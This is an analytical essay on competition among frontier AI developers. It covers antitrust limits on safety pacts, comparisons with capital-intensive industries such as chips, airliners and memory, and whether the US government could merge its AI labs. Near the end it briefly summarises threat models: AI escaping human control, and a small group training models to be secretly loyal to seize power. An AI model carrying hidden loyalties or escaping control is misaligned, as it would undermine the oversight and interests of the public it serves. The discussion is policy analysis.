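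Cooperation on testing is easier to defend. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Lehane doesn't expect to need a waiver and points to airlines, which share sensitive safety information. The Obama administration clarified that companies may share information to defend against cyberattacks. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, wants the agencies to presume that joint AI research is lawful if it is limited to purposes such as testing. The legal risk rises when labs move from sharing test results to agreeing on when to release a model.

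In July, senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to exempt some safety cooperation from antitrust law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators also tried to add an exemption to a defence bill. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in a personal capacity that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration dismissed AI companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging" in October. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the proposal "a cartel by another name".

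### Would a pact protect its members?

A slowdown that applied only to the leaders would help everyone else catch up. If the leaders slowed from 14 ECI points a year to 7 while Chinese developers continued at 14, an 8-point lead would disappear in about 14 months. Catching up would probably take somewhat longer, because followers learn from the leaders' models and would have less to copy.

Whether a pact would protect its members from competition depends on the regulations that come with it. Ferguson worries that the companies are also asking for rules that would keep newcomers out. Expensive audits or licences could do that if they applied to every developer. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that OpenAI supports, would require audits only of the top labs, so it is a poor example of a barrier to small companies. It might still discourage a developer behind the top labs from growing large enough to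 be audited.

A pact to slow AI development would tend to preserve the existing order among its members. The leader would have less chance to pull away, and a trailing member such as xAI would have more time to improve, so the pact would work against dominance by a single company. But if the members jointly decided how capable models could become and who could use them, governments and customers would face a single bloc on those questions, even while the companies competed on price. Chinese developers could limit the bloc's power as long as they stayed outside it and close behind.

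Members would also be tempted to cheat. Suppose each earns 25 a year under the pact and 16 a year if it collapses, but a member that secretly trains a better model earns 60 in the year before the others find out. The cheater gains 35 once and then loses 9 a year, so the losses take about four years to cancel the gain. In AI, the cheater might also keep its lead, leaving the others with no way to punish it.

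Labs would therefore need a way to check what their rivals were training. They could let outside inspectors in, but companies that distrust one another may not accept the results without an authority that can impose penalties. A law such as Amodei's proposed waiting period would provide that authority, and it would avoid the antitrust problem because the government would set the limit. It would also give the government considerable power over how far ahead any American lab could get.

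## Why did some capital-intensive industries end with one firm and others with several?

Rising costs have driven most competitors out of several advanced industries, sometimes leaving one firm and sometimes a few. Taiwan's TSMC leads in making advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. But two companies build large airliners, and three make most computer memory. The number of survivors depended more on whether followers could get the leader's know-how, and whether anyone paid to keep a second supplier in business, than on how fast costs rose. Frontier AI most resembles the computer memory industry, which suggests that a few developers will survive rather than one.

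### Leading-edge chips: from 26 makers to three

Chip makers name each manufacturing generation after a length in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a more advanced chip. tmychow counts 26 manufacturers at the 130 nm generation of the early 2000s and three at 7 nm in 2020. In 2026 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could still compete at the most advanced generations, according to Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026*. But TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, as Epoch AI notes.

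The rising cost of factories explains much of the consolidation in chipmaking. According to the WTO's *From Fabless to Fabs Everywhere*, a leading-edge factory cost about $200 million in 1983 and well over $20 billion in the early 2020s, doubling about every six years. A factory for 2 nm chips now costs more than $30 billion.

GlobalFoundries, an American chip manufacturer, stopped developing 7 nm chips in August 2018. According to AnandTech's *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development*, the company had only one leading-edge factory, which could start 60,000 wafers a month. (Wafers are the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips.) If a new generation costs $3 billion to develop and the factory then runs at full capacity for four years, each wafer has to bring in about $1,000 just to repay the development cost. A competitor with four times the output needs only about $260 per wafer.

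IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development* reported that AMD, once GlobalFoundries' biggest processor customer, took its 7 nm work to TSMC. So the leader, TSMC, grew partly because a follower had stopped developing 7 nm chips. TSMC also had an advantage with customers wary of Samsung and Intel, because it doesn't sell chips of its own.

Staying at the leading edge of chipmaking has been expensive. TSMC has put 30% to 50% of its revenue into factories and equipment in most years since 2009, according to ICLE's *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*. ICLE, a think tank usually sceptical of antitrust action, describes each generation of chip technology as a new race in which the leader can fall behind. That is a fair description of the firms still competing, since TSMC did pass Intel, but none of the manufacturers that dropped out has returned to the leading edge.

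Know-how has spread slowly too. ITIF (2024), another American think tank, judged that China's SMIC was probably about five years behind TSMC. An industry analyst it quotes said Chinese makers were still two generations behind, as they had been ten years earlier. A follower can't learn chip manufacturing from published papers, because much of it consists of adjustments that engineers work out on the factory floor. SMIC also can't buy the most advanced machines, because the Dutch government won't let ASML sell them to China.

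Governments now help pay for extra chip factories. Companies surveyed by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) planned more than $200 billion of American chip projects by 2032 and expected governments to cover 19% of the cost on average. But the US subsidizes TSMC as well as Intel and Samsung, so the subsidies more reliably add a second location than a second company.

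### EUV lithography: customers pay for a monopoly

A lithography machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a wafer, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light can draw finer patterns than the light used in older machines. VerWey (2024) recounts in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* that Nikon and Canon of Japan led the lithography market in the mid-1990s. In 1997, an industry task force ranked EUV only fourth among the candidates for the next lithography technology.

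Both Japanese companies put much of their money into the wrong candidates. Canon stopped working on X-rays in 2001, and Nikon gave up on electron beams in 2005. Meanwhile Intel led a group of chip companies that committed $250 million to EUV research at American national laboratories. The US government would not let the group license its results to Japanese toolmakers, but it let ASML join in 1999. The group's former head later blamed the government's refusal for the lack of strong competition in EUV.

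Rising costs then drove out ASML's competitors. In 2001 ASML and Nikon were quoting $15 million to $20 million for an EUV machine. The price had reached $120 million by 2010 and about $350 million by 2023, roughly 20 times the original quote. Canon dropped out in 2009 and Nikon in 2011. ASML took two more years to ship a production system, and the first products with EUV-made chips did not go on sale until 2019. One speaker at a 2005 conference had predicted, "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." A competitor would have had to pay for all those years of development without knowing whether the machines would ever work.

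Intel had tried to keep a second supplier of EUV machines, buying $90 million of Nikon's bonds in 2003 partly to get Nikon to commit fully to the technology. By 2012 only ASML was left, and it was short of cash. Intel invested $4 billion in ASML, and Samsung and TSMC invested $1 billion each, because they needed a working machine more than they needed a choice of suppliers.

Older machines limit ASML's power somewhat. ASML estimates that they can make a 7 nm chip in 34 lithography steps, compared with nine on newer machines. To make machines for finer chips, a competitor would have to recreate a network of more than 5,000 specialised suppliers, according to The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips*. Canon is trying to avoid that by stamping the pattern onto the wafer, like a printing press.

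### Large airliners: a second company that governments wanted

Developing a large airliner has also become much more expensive. Boeing spent roughly $1 billion on the 747 in the late 1960s, and Airbus spent around €25 billion on the A380 in the 2000s. Before adjusting for inflation, that is a doubling about every eight years.

American airliner makers dropped out one at a time. Convair's jets sold so badly in the early 1960s that its owner left the market. Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas then each designed a three-engine wide-body, and the two entered service less than a year apart, in 1971 and 1972. There was not enough demand for both. Lockheed sold about 250, lost around $2.5 billion and announced in 1981 that it would stop making them. McDonnell Douglas outlasted Lockheed but was left too weak to keep up with Boeing.

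Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. The European Commission put Boeing's share of the market at 64%, Airbus's at 30% and McDonnell Douglas's at 6%. The FTC let the deal through because most airlines no longer considered buying McDonnell Douglas aircraft. Without Airbus, which European governments had set up in 1970 and supported with loans, Boeing would have been close to a monopoly.

Airlines can switch between Boeing and Airbus, but only slowly, because they have to retrain pilots and mechanics, stock different parts, and often wait several years for new aircraft. In the 1990s Boeing also signed 20-year exclusive deals with American, Delta and Continental, which it promised the European Commission not to enforce. The waiting lists protected Boeing when regulators grounded its 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes. Airbus delivered 863 aircraft that year to Boeing's 380, but it could not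 build enough to take over Boeing's customers. AI developers that are short of chips also have difficulty taking on a rival's customers when the rival has problems.

Other companies have found it very hard to join Boeing and Airbus in this market. Bombardier of Canada spent about $6 billion on a well-regarded small airliner, the C Series, and in 2018 handed control of it to Airbus without receiving any cash. China's state-owned Comac has sold its C919 mostly to Chinese airlines. Boeing and Airbus also benefit from long-lived designs, which let them spread their costs over decades. Boeing still sells versions of the 737, which first flew in 1967.

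### Computer memory: three survivors of a long price war

Dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, holds the data that a computer is working on. Intel sold the first widely used DRAM chip in 1970 but left the business in 1985, after Japanese companies had undercut it. Samsung, a newcomer, entered in 1983 with a design licensed from Micron, a struggling American maker, and was the world's largest producer by the early 1990s.

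More than a dozen companies made DRAM in the mid-1990s. Most left the industry through mergers or bankruptcy when prices collapsed. Germany's Qimonda filed for insolvency in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012. Micron bought Elpida the next year. Since then, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have made more than 90% of the world's DRAM.

Memory from different makers follows the same technical standards, so computer makers can buy from all three and switch between them easily. A producer with older technology can still sell its chips, but each one costs it more to make. Say a chip costs the leader 80 to make and the follower 100. If the price is 130 in a shortage and 85 in a glut, the follower earns 30 per chip in good years and loses 15 in bad ones. It can survive as long as at least one year in three is good, which is why the exits came in clusters during long gluts.

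State support kept some followers in business through the gluts. Hynix could easily have disappeared in 2001, but Korean banks, several of them state-owned, rescued it. The United States responded by imposing duties of about 44% on its chips. Hynix later specialised in high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large quantities. As demand shifted to this product, Hynix passed Samsung in early 2025 to lead DRAM sales for the first time.

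The American Economic Liberties Project (2024), which campaigns against corporate power, argues that the consolidation of chip making was not inevitable. Its example is memory chips, which need factories about as complex and expensive as those for advanced processors, yet have an "intensely competitive" market. The group concludes that business practices and policy caused the consolidation in the rest of chip making. Memory is good evidence that high capital costs don't have to end in monopoly. But the memory industry also consolidated, from more than a dozen firms to three, and its firms have not always competed intensely. Samsung and Hynix pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices between 1999 and 2002.

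### Web search: a monopoly that users could leave with one click

People can switch search engines without the retraining that pilots need to switch aircraft. Even so, Google's share of American searches rose from about 80% in 2009 to almost 90% in 2020, according to the federal court that ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. Microsoft's Bing had about 6%.

tmychow explains Google's rise by a difference in quality that anyone could see, together with a lucky introduction. Yahoo, the earlier leader, had used Google to answer its users' searches, so people were already used to Google's results. After that, habit kept them there, since few people try the same search on several engines. tmychow thinks a chatbot could win the same position if it stayed ahead by a margin that ordinary users noticed without looking at benchmarks.

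The court put more weight on defaults, the search engines that browsers and phones use unless someone changes them. In 2021 Google paid Apple and other companies $26.3 billion to be the default. Bing handled about 80% of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, compared with 6% overall. Some Edge users may prefer Bing anyway, but that difference is hard to explain by preference alone.

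Only part of Google's know-how spread to competitors. Google's founders published their basic ranking method in 1998, but competitors never had as many searches to learn from. Running a full search engine also became too expensive for most competitors. Yahoo agreed in 2009 to use Microsoft's results, which left Google and Microsoft as the only large American companies still indexing the whole web. Microsoft kept paying for Bing with profits from its other businesses, and Bing remained a distant second.

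Chatbots have since begun to compete with search. Partly for that reason, the court did not force Google to sell its Chrome browser when it decided on remedies in September 2025. It did ban exclusive deals and order Google to share some data with competitors.

### How Intel lost its lead in PC processors

IBM chose an Intel processor for its first PC in 1981 but did not want to depend on a single supplier, so Intel licensed its designs to AMD. PC software ran only on compatible processors, which shut out nearly all other chipmakers. According to tmychow's figures, Intel had 80% to 90% of the market within ten years. Intel later stopped sharing its designs, and AMD had to develop its own.

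AMD reached about a quarter of the market in the mid-2000s with better processors, but had lost most of that share by 2015. Intel was large enough to recover from one weak generation. It had also given computer makers rebates that AMD said depended on their not buying from AMD, and in 2009 it paid AMD $1.25 billion to settle the dispute.

Intel lost its technical lead with its 10 nm chips, which arrived after what IEEE Spectrum counted as a five-year gap between generations. TSMC was already selling equivalent chips, and AMD could use TSMC's process without paying for a factory. ICLE credits TSMC's lead to its early investment in EUV lithography. That investment probably widened the lead rather than created it, since TSMC began offering 7 nm chips in 2018, a year before the first EUV-made products.

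Intel kept its technical lead for about a quarter of a century, and ending it took both a serious failure by Intel and a change in how the industry worked. For most of that time, a challenger had to design better processors and also build better factories. Once TSMC was manufacturing chips for any customer, AMD needed only the designs. Cloud companies play a similar role in AI by renting data centres to several labs. Intel still sold most PC processors in 2025, though, so a company can lose its technical lead years before it loses its customers.

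### When does an industry concentrate?

Beraja and Buera (2025) model how a crowded new industry turns into one with a few large firms in *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*. Small firms enter, and each pays a fixed cost to stay in business. Each has the same chance of finding an innovation that lets it produce on a large scale. As more firms succeed, the gain from finding the innovation shrinks, and eventually the small firms leave.

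How suddenly they leave depends on how big the advantage of a large firm is. If it is small, the others can make a living as they are, and the number of firms changes little. If it is huge, a small firm earns almost nothing today and stays only for the chance of becoming large. It should therefore stay as long as:

**yearly chance of success × value of succeeding ≥ yearly cost of staying in**

Because every small firm makes the same calculation, they all stay until one more success makes the reward for succeeding too small, and then they all leave at once. This can happen even if large firms' advantage isn't enormous. In one numerical example, it is enough that small firms' production costs are twice those of large firms.

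The formula helps explain why AI developers behind the leaders keep spending. Suppose one spends $10 billion a year on research and has a 5% chance each year of joining the leaders. Continuing makes sense as long as a leading position is worth at least $200 billion. Investors value the top developers far above that, so continuing looks reasonable even for a company that will probably fail to catch up. If the value of a leading position fell below $200 billion, every developer with the same odds and costs would want to stop at about the same time.

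In the model, the number of firms can stay high until just before the shakeout, so the number of developers close to the frontier is a less useful warning sign than it first appears. A fall in what investors think a leading position is worth would probably be an earlier sign.

The model doesn't predict a date for AI. In another example, each small firm has a 2% chance of succeeding each year, and the industry ends up with three large firms. If ten small firms were always trying, the third success would come after about 15 years on average. If each firm's chance were 20%, it would take a year and a half.

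Beraja and Buera also measured how unequal in size firms are in 155 digital and AI industries in the United States, using data on venture-backed companies. In the typical industry, a firm near the top of the size range was about 40 times as large as one near the bottom. In the American car industry, the ratio was 33 when the number of firms peaked, after two decades of entry and before the shakeout that left a few large companies. The number of firms in almost all the digital industries had peaked only recently. These findings suggest that the digital industries are early in the cycle and may go through a sharper shakeout than cars did.

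The comparison is rough, and a difference between 33 and 40 is too small to support a strong conclusion. It measures digital firms by employees and car makers by cars sold. The employment data come only in brackets, and the top one runs from 251 to 10,000 people, so a frontier lab with several thousand employees counts the same as a firm with 300. The machine-learning category also includes many companies that only build products on other developers' models.

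Beraja and Buera conclude that governments can often wait to see whether an industry becomes too concentrated, as long as they are committed to acting if it does. The OECD warns that acting late could let concentration become entrenched. One extension of Beraja and Buera's model gives some support to that worry. In it, the first large firm can cheaply make its rivals unprofitable, and the industry becomes a monopoly after one firm succeeds unless the government can stop it or credibly threaten to. The search case suggests how this can happen, since Google could afford to pay to be the default search engine and smaller search engines couldn't.

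The model also fits AI poorly because it assumes that a firm never leaves once it has become large. Meta nearly caught the leader in 2024 and then fell far behind. If success is that temporary, a leading position is worth less but opens up more often.

### How frontier AI compares

The table compares the six industries with frontier AI on five points that could affect how many firms survive.

| Industry and outcome | How fast did the cost of the frontier rise? | Did know-how spread? | Who paid for a second supplier? | Could buyers switch? | Did the technology change under the leader? |
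|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge chips: TSMC well ahead of two others | Factory costs doubled about every 6 years | Slowly, with SMIC about 5 years behind | Governments, though they also paid TSMC | Yes, after redesigning their chips | Yes, and Intel fell behind |
| EUV machines: ASML alone | Prices rose about 20-fold in 22 years | Very little | Intel briefly, before it paid ASML | No | Yes, and Nikon and Canon bet on other methods |
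| Large airliners: Boeing and Airbus | Development costs doubled about every 8 years | Slowly | European governments | Slowly | Rarely |
| Memory: three main firms | Much as for other advanced chips | Yes, through licences | Korean and Japanese banks and governments | Easily | Yes, and SK Hynix passed Samsung |
| Web search: Google | To billions of dollars a year | Methods partly, user data hardly | Microsoft, from its other profits | Easily, but few did | Not until chatbots |
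| PC processors: Intel for about 25 years, then contested | Much as for other advanced chips | At first, through a licence to AMD | IBM | To AMD, but hardly to anyone else | Yes, when TSMC opened advanced factories to rivals |
| Frontier AI: several leaders so far | OpenAI's compute spending triples every year | Within months | Cloud companies and other investors | Often, with some effort | Yes, with reasoning models in 2024 |

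Costs are rising far faster in AI than they did in other capital-intensive industries. The price of a leading chip factory historically took about nine years to triple, while OpenAI's compute spending triples in one. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because some of OpenAI's spending goes to serving a growing number of customers. Still, chip makers had decades to merge, find partners or move into cheaper products as the most advanced chips became too expensive to make, while AI developers may have only a few years.

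On the other points, memory chips are the closest match to AI. Followers could license the leaders' methods, much as AI developers copy published research and train on each other's output. Buyers could split their orders among several suppliers, and banks and governments rescued companies that would otherwise have failed. New generations also arrived often enough for a follower to catch up. AI is even more open to followers than memory was. Chinese developers are about seven months behind, while Samsung took around ten years to reach the top. An AI model also stays in front for only weeks, so a developer that misses one generation soon gets another chance.

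Unlike AI models, however, memory chips are all much the same, so a computer maker loses nothing by buying from the second-best producer at the same price. A company that gives long tasks to the second-best AI model may lose a good deal. To that extent, AI resembles leading-edge processors, whose buyers moved to TSMC when it had the best technology.

How many AI developers are likely to survive depends on which of these two industries AI follows. If it follows memory, rising costs will leave perhaps three developers, a downturn will probably decide which ones, and another could still take the lead. If it follows leading-edge chips, one developer could end up so far ahead that the others matter mainly because governments support them.

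The two industries differ most clearly in how fast know-how spreads, and in AI it could start to spread more slowly. Leading labs have begun to keep more of their methods secret. AI systems will also do more of the labs' research, and they can't take what they have learned to a job at a competitor. If followers' lag grew from months to years, leading-edge chips would become the better comparison.

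Consumer chatbots more closely resemble web search, because people form habits, few compare answers from several products, and phone makers can choose a default. ChatGPT's shrinking share of visits shows that its users' habit has so far been weaker than that of Google's users. But one company could still come to dominate the consumer market while businesses keep dividing their spending among several.

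### Famous monopolies are a biased sample

TSMC, ASML and Google are well known because they came to dominate their markets. A fair test would start with every industry in which the cost of staying at the frontier was rising quickly and count how many ended with one firm. Suppose ten out of 100 such industries became monopolies, and writers picked half of the monopolies as examples but only one in twenty of the others. Their examples would include five monopolies and four or five other industries, so monopoly would seem to be the outcome about half the time instead of one time in ten.

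Less famous cases suggest that several firms often survive. By the late 1930s, General Motors, Ford and Chrysler made most American cars, in an industry that once had about 275 producers. Three companies make nearly all hard disk drives, and three groups make most engines for large airliners. This list is not a random sample either, but it shows that the answer can easily change with the choice of examples.

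Defining a market narrowly can also make an industry look like a monopoly. TechSpot's *When it comes to semiconductors, leading is not everything* reported that more than 90% of the world's chip-making capacity at the time was at 10 nm or above, where many companies compete. ASML makes every EUV machine, but about 90% of lithography machines overall. AI customers also have far more choice below the frontier.

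The date when the examples are chosen matters just as much. In 1995 Nikon and Canon would have been the obvious examples of leaders in lithography, and in 2010 Intel would have been the standard example of a permanent lead. The leads of TSMC and ASML may look equally temporary in 2040.

Economy-wide studies avoid the first of these problems. In *From Good to Bad Concentration*, Covarrubias, Gutiérrez and Philippon examined profits, investment and market shares across American industries. In the 1990s, concentration tended to come with tougher price competition and more productive leaders. After 2000, it came with higher prices, less investment and leaders that were harder to displace. This is a reason to take entrenchment among AI leaders seriously, but an industry can have three or four entrenched leaders.

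## Could the United States government merge its AI labs?

A government could reduce several American developers to one without waiting for any to win in the market. In December 2026 the US government could influence when the leading labs released their models and who could use them, but it had no clear legal power to combine the labs. Its actions that year put several labs under one authority but left them as separate companies. A merger would probably require a new law, and Congress is unlikely to pass one without a serious shock.

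### From customer to owner

Governments can control much of a company's work without owning it. The table lists forms of control from weakest to strongest.

| Form of control | Legal power | Effect on the number of independent developers |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Ordinary government purchasing | None, and the money may keep weaker labs going |
| Security rules | Contract terms, or a new law for labs that don't sell to the government | Little at first, though high costs could drive out smaller labs |
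| Control over releases | Export controls, or voluntary agreements | None, but every lab needs the consent of the same officials |
| Equity stakes | Agreement with the company, plus money from Congress if the government pays | None, unless the government favours the labs it partly owns |
| Directed production | Defense Production Act, Title I | None on paper, though the government chooses part of each lab's work |
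| Joint project | Voluntary agreement under Title VII of the same Act, or a new law | Falls to one if all the labs pool their chips and researchers |
| Nationalisation | A new law, with compensation for the owners | Falls to one if the state merges what it buys |

Government purchasing tends to keep several labs in business. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But contracts of that size now matter little to the leading labs. Anthropic, for example, earned about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026.

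Having several suppliers also helps the government in a dispute with one of them. In early 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of Claude or lose its contract, according to the American Security Project. Anthropic would not allow autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work. If the Pentagon had depended on one merged lab, it would have had no other supplier to turn to.

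### What the Defense Production Act could force

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, probably meaning Title I, which contains two quite different powers. The government can put its own orders ahead of other customers', which it does regularly. It can also make companies accept contracts, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as the president thinks necessary. Presidents used this allocation power to ration metals during the Korean War and have hardly used it since.

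Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a reasonable case if it only demanded Claude without the contract's restrictions, because the model would stay the same. Its case would be weaker if it ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude. A retrained model looks like a new product, and under the Act's regulations companies can normally refuse orders for things they don't supply. Courts have also become sceptical of officials who claim vast powers under unclear laws.

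An order to merge two labs would stretch the Act even further, because it would change who owns and runs a company as well as what it sells. The original Act let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president would find it hard to take over a company without such a law. In 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress.

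The allocation power might offer a way around this, because data centres are facilities and AI chips are scarce. A president could try to assign most of the country's AI computing power to one project, which would leave the other labs in existence but unable to train competitive models. No court has ruled on anything like it.

The labs could also join a project willingly. Title VII lets the government arrange voluntary agreements with private companies and gives companies that keep to them a defence against antitrust suits. That would remove a large legal obstacle to a joint project, though it would not give any lab a reason to join.

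Congress seems more inclined to narrow the Act than to widen it. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. Most of the Act's powers are also temporary. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending law, extends them only to 11 December 2026. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap became law in early September.

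Hegseth never used the Act against Anthropic. Lawfare reports that by the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped the idea and had instead labelled the company a supply-chain risk and banned its products across the government. Lawfare judged that this label, too, went beyond what the law allows. But officials can gain a lot from a threat of uncertain legality, since a company may give in rather than spend months in court.

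### Shares in the labs

President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. Anthropic was not taking part. In July, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cited a Financial Times report that Sam Altman had suggested giving the government 5% of each leading company, which would be worth $50 billion for a company valued at $1 trillion.

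The companies might get something in return. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

Small government stakes in the labs would not merge them. The government took about 10% of Intel in August 2025 and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most questions, and Intel remained an independent company. Competition would be in more danger if the government owned part of some labs and not others. If it held shares in OpenAI and xAI but not in Anthropic, for example, it would profit by favouring OpenAI and xAI when it awarded contracts or reviewed new models.

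To take over a whole lab, the government would have to pay its owners fairly, as the Constitution requires, and the leading labs are worth close to a trillion dollars each. In 2025 Congress set aside $1 billion for purchases under the Defense Production Act, about a thousandth of the price of one lab. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the administration has been spending that money on projects such as a gas pipeline and power lines. Google's lab would be even harder to buy because the government would first have to separate it from the rest of Google.

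### Who wants a single project?

The best-known forecast of a government project is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to decide military power and doubted that start-ups could protect it from Chinese spies. Aschenbrenner thought the labs and cloud companies might join more or less voluntarily, much as defence contractors work for the Pentagon, so the government would not need to seize anyone's property. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

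In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, a reference to the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The commission wanted Congress to fund long contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating. Despite the name, the government could do both and still have several labs competing with one another.

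The same is true of the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 and also compared to the Manhattan Project. It connects the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can use AI on them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were among the 24 organisations that signed up in its first weeks, and each kept its own models.

Others want public ownership for different reasons. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and does not want oligarchs to control it. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the free-market R Street Institute, replies that every communications revolution has produced similar demands for central control.

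One objection comes from people who take the military stakes as seriously as Aschenbrenner does. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would respond if the United States were building a decisive weapon. It might sabotage the project, and one large, visible project would be an obvious target.

### How much faster would one project be?

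Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, is the most careful comparison of one project with several. They begin with the usual argument for merging. If the United States put all its computing power into one project, it could move faster, gain a larger lead over China, and then have time to slow down when AI became dangerous.

The compute estimates for the five leading American developers give a rough idea of the gain. Together they had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. If effective compute grows 8.5-fold a year, as assumed earlier for followers, then:

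**head start = log(3.5) / log(8.5) ≈ 0.59 years**

Pooling everything would put the project about seven months ahead of where OpenAI would have been, which would double the average American lead over China. But the gain would come only once, and the estimate assumes that the chips work well together. The labs use several incompatible kinds of chip in data centres across the country, and SpaceX had trouble combining even its own.

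Hadshar and Davidson give several reasons why the lead might not grow. A large government project would probably be more bureaucratic, and having fewer teams trying different ideas might reduce innovation. If the project progressed 20% more slowly than separate labs would have, the seven-month lead would be gone in just under three years. A seven-month interruption to move people and equipment would erase it by the time work resumed.

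China might also merge its labs in response. If it pooled four labs of equal size, it would gain about eight months by the same formula, and the American lead would end up slightly smaller than before.

### Hadshar and Davidson's case against merging

Merging would end the race between American labs, which might otherwise neglect safety to release their models first. But Hadshar and Davidson think that regulation could also restrain that race, and that competition sometimes rewards caution. Rivals examine each other's models for faults, and a lab may publish safety research to look more responsible than the others.

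They are also unsure whether merging the labs would improve security. One project would have fewer systems to guard and could draw on the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would try harder and probably start sooner. A very large project might also have more people and buildings to protect than several small ones.

Hadshar and Davidson's main objection to a merger is that it would concentrate power. Today a lab that misuses its models has competitors with the skill to notice and a reason to tell people. A merged project would have no such competitors in the West. It would also face less pressure to sell its best models, so it could end up with much better AI than the public has. And because there is only one president, a single project would probably work more closely with the White House than any of five labs could. Hadshar and Davidson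 worry that a small group could then use the project to seize power, perhaps by training models to be secretly loyal to that group.

Rules could limit some of this. For example, the project might be restricted to training models and testing their safety, and might have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies that adapt and sell them. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would hold. Competing labs sell good models because they would otherwise lose customers, whereas a government project would share them only as long as the policy lasted.

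They tentatively conclude that merging would probably do more harm than good, mostly because of this concentration of power. They call the question very unclear and think that how well the projects are designed matters more than how many there are.

### What could change that conclusion?

A single project might be the only way to keep China from getting the models. If the project sold nothing to the public, Chinese developers could no longer train on its models' answers, which might lengthen their lag from about seven months to 13, by the estimate given earlier. But it would also give up the revenue from those sales. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of about $131 billion in October 2026, and taxpayers would have to replace whatever part of that now pays for research.

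Regulation may also fail to slow the race between labs. Amodei's 60-day waiting period was still only a proposal in December 2026. But a Congress that can't agree on that would probably struggle to design a national project with reliable limits on its power. As Hadshar and Davidson point out, regulation and a national project both need a competent government.

Whether a merger is worthwhile also depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. Suppose a merger would reduce that risk by a fifth. That would be a reduction of 2 percentage points if the risk is 10%, or 10 points if it is 50%. If the merger also raised the chance of an equally disastrous dictatorship by 5 points, it would be a mistake in the first case and worthwhile in the second. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, so people who think it is much higher could accept the rest of their analysis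 and still want a single project.

Hadshar and Davidson reject the argument that the government should plan a merger now because one is bound to happen anyway. They argue that high costs may leave a few labs rather than one, and that the government can get what it needs through contracts. To stop a leader from pulling far ahead, they suggest making it sell rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. If effective compute grows 8.5-fold a year, such a model would be about 13 months old. Chinese developers are already less than 13 months behind, so the rule would do little at today's pace. It would matter if automated research suddenly sped up the leader, which might then gain a tenfold advantage in weeks.

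On the evidence so far, the case against merging seems stronger. The most concrete benefit of a merger is a head start of about seven months, which China or ordinary bureaucracy could erase. Independent labs would be much harder to restore once their staff, chips and customers had moved into one organisation.

### What the government did in 2026

The government spent the year gaining influence over model releases. On 2 June Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under it, the National Security Agency uses secret tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and the government helps choose those partners. The order explicitly does not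 authorise compulsory licensing.

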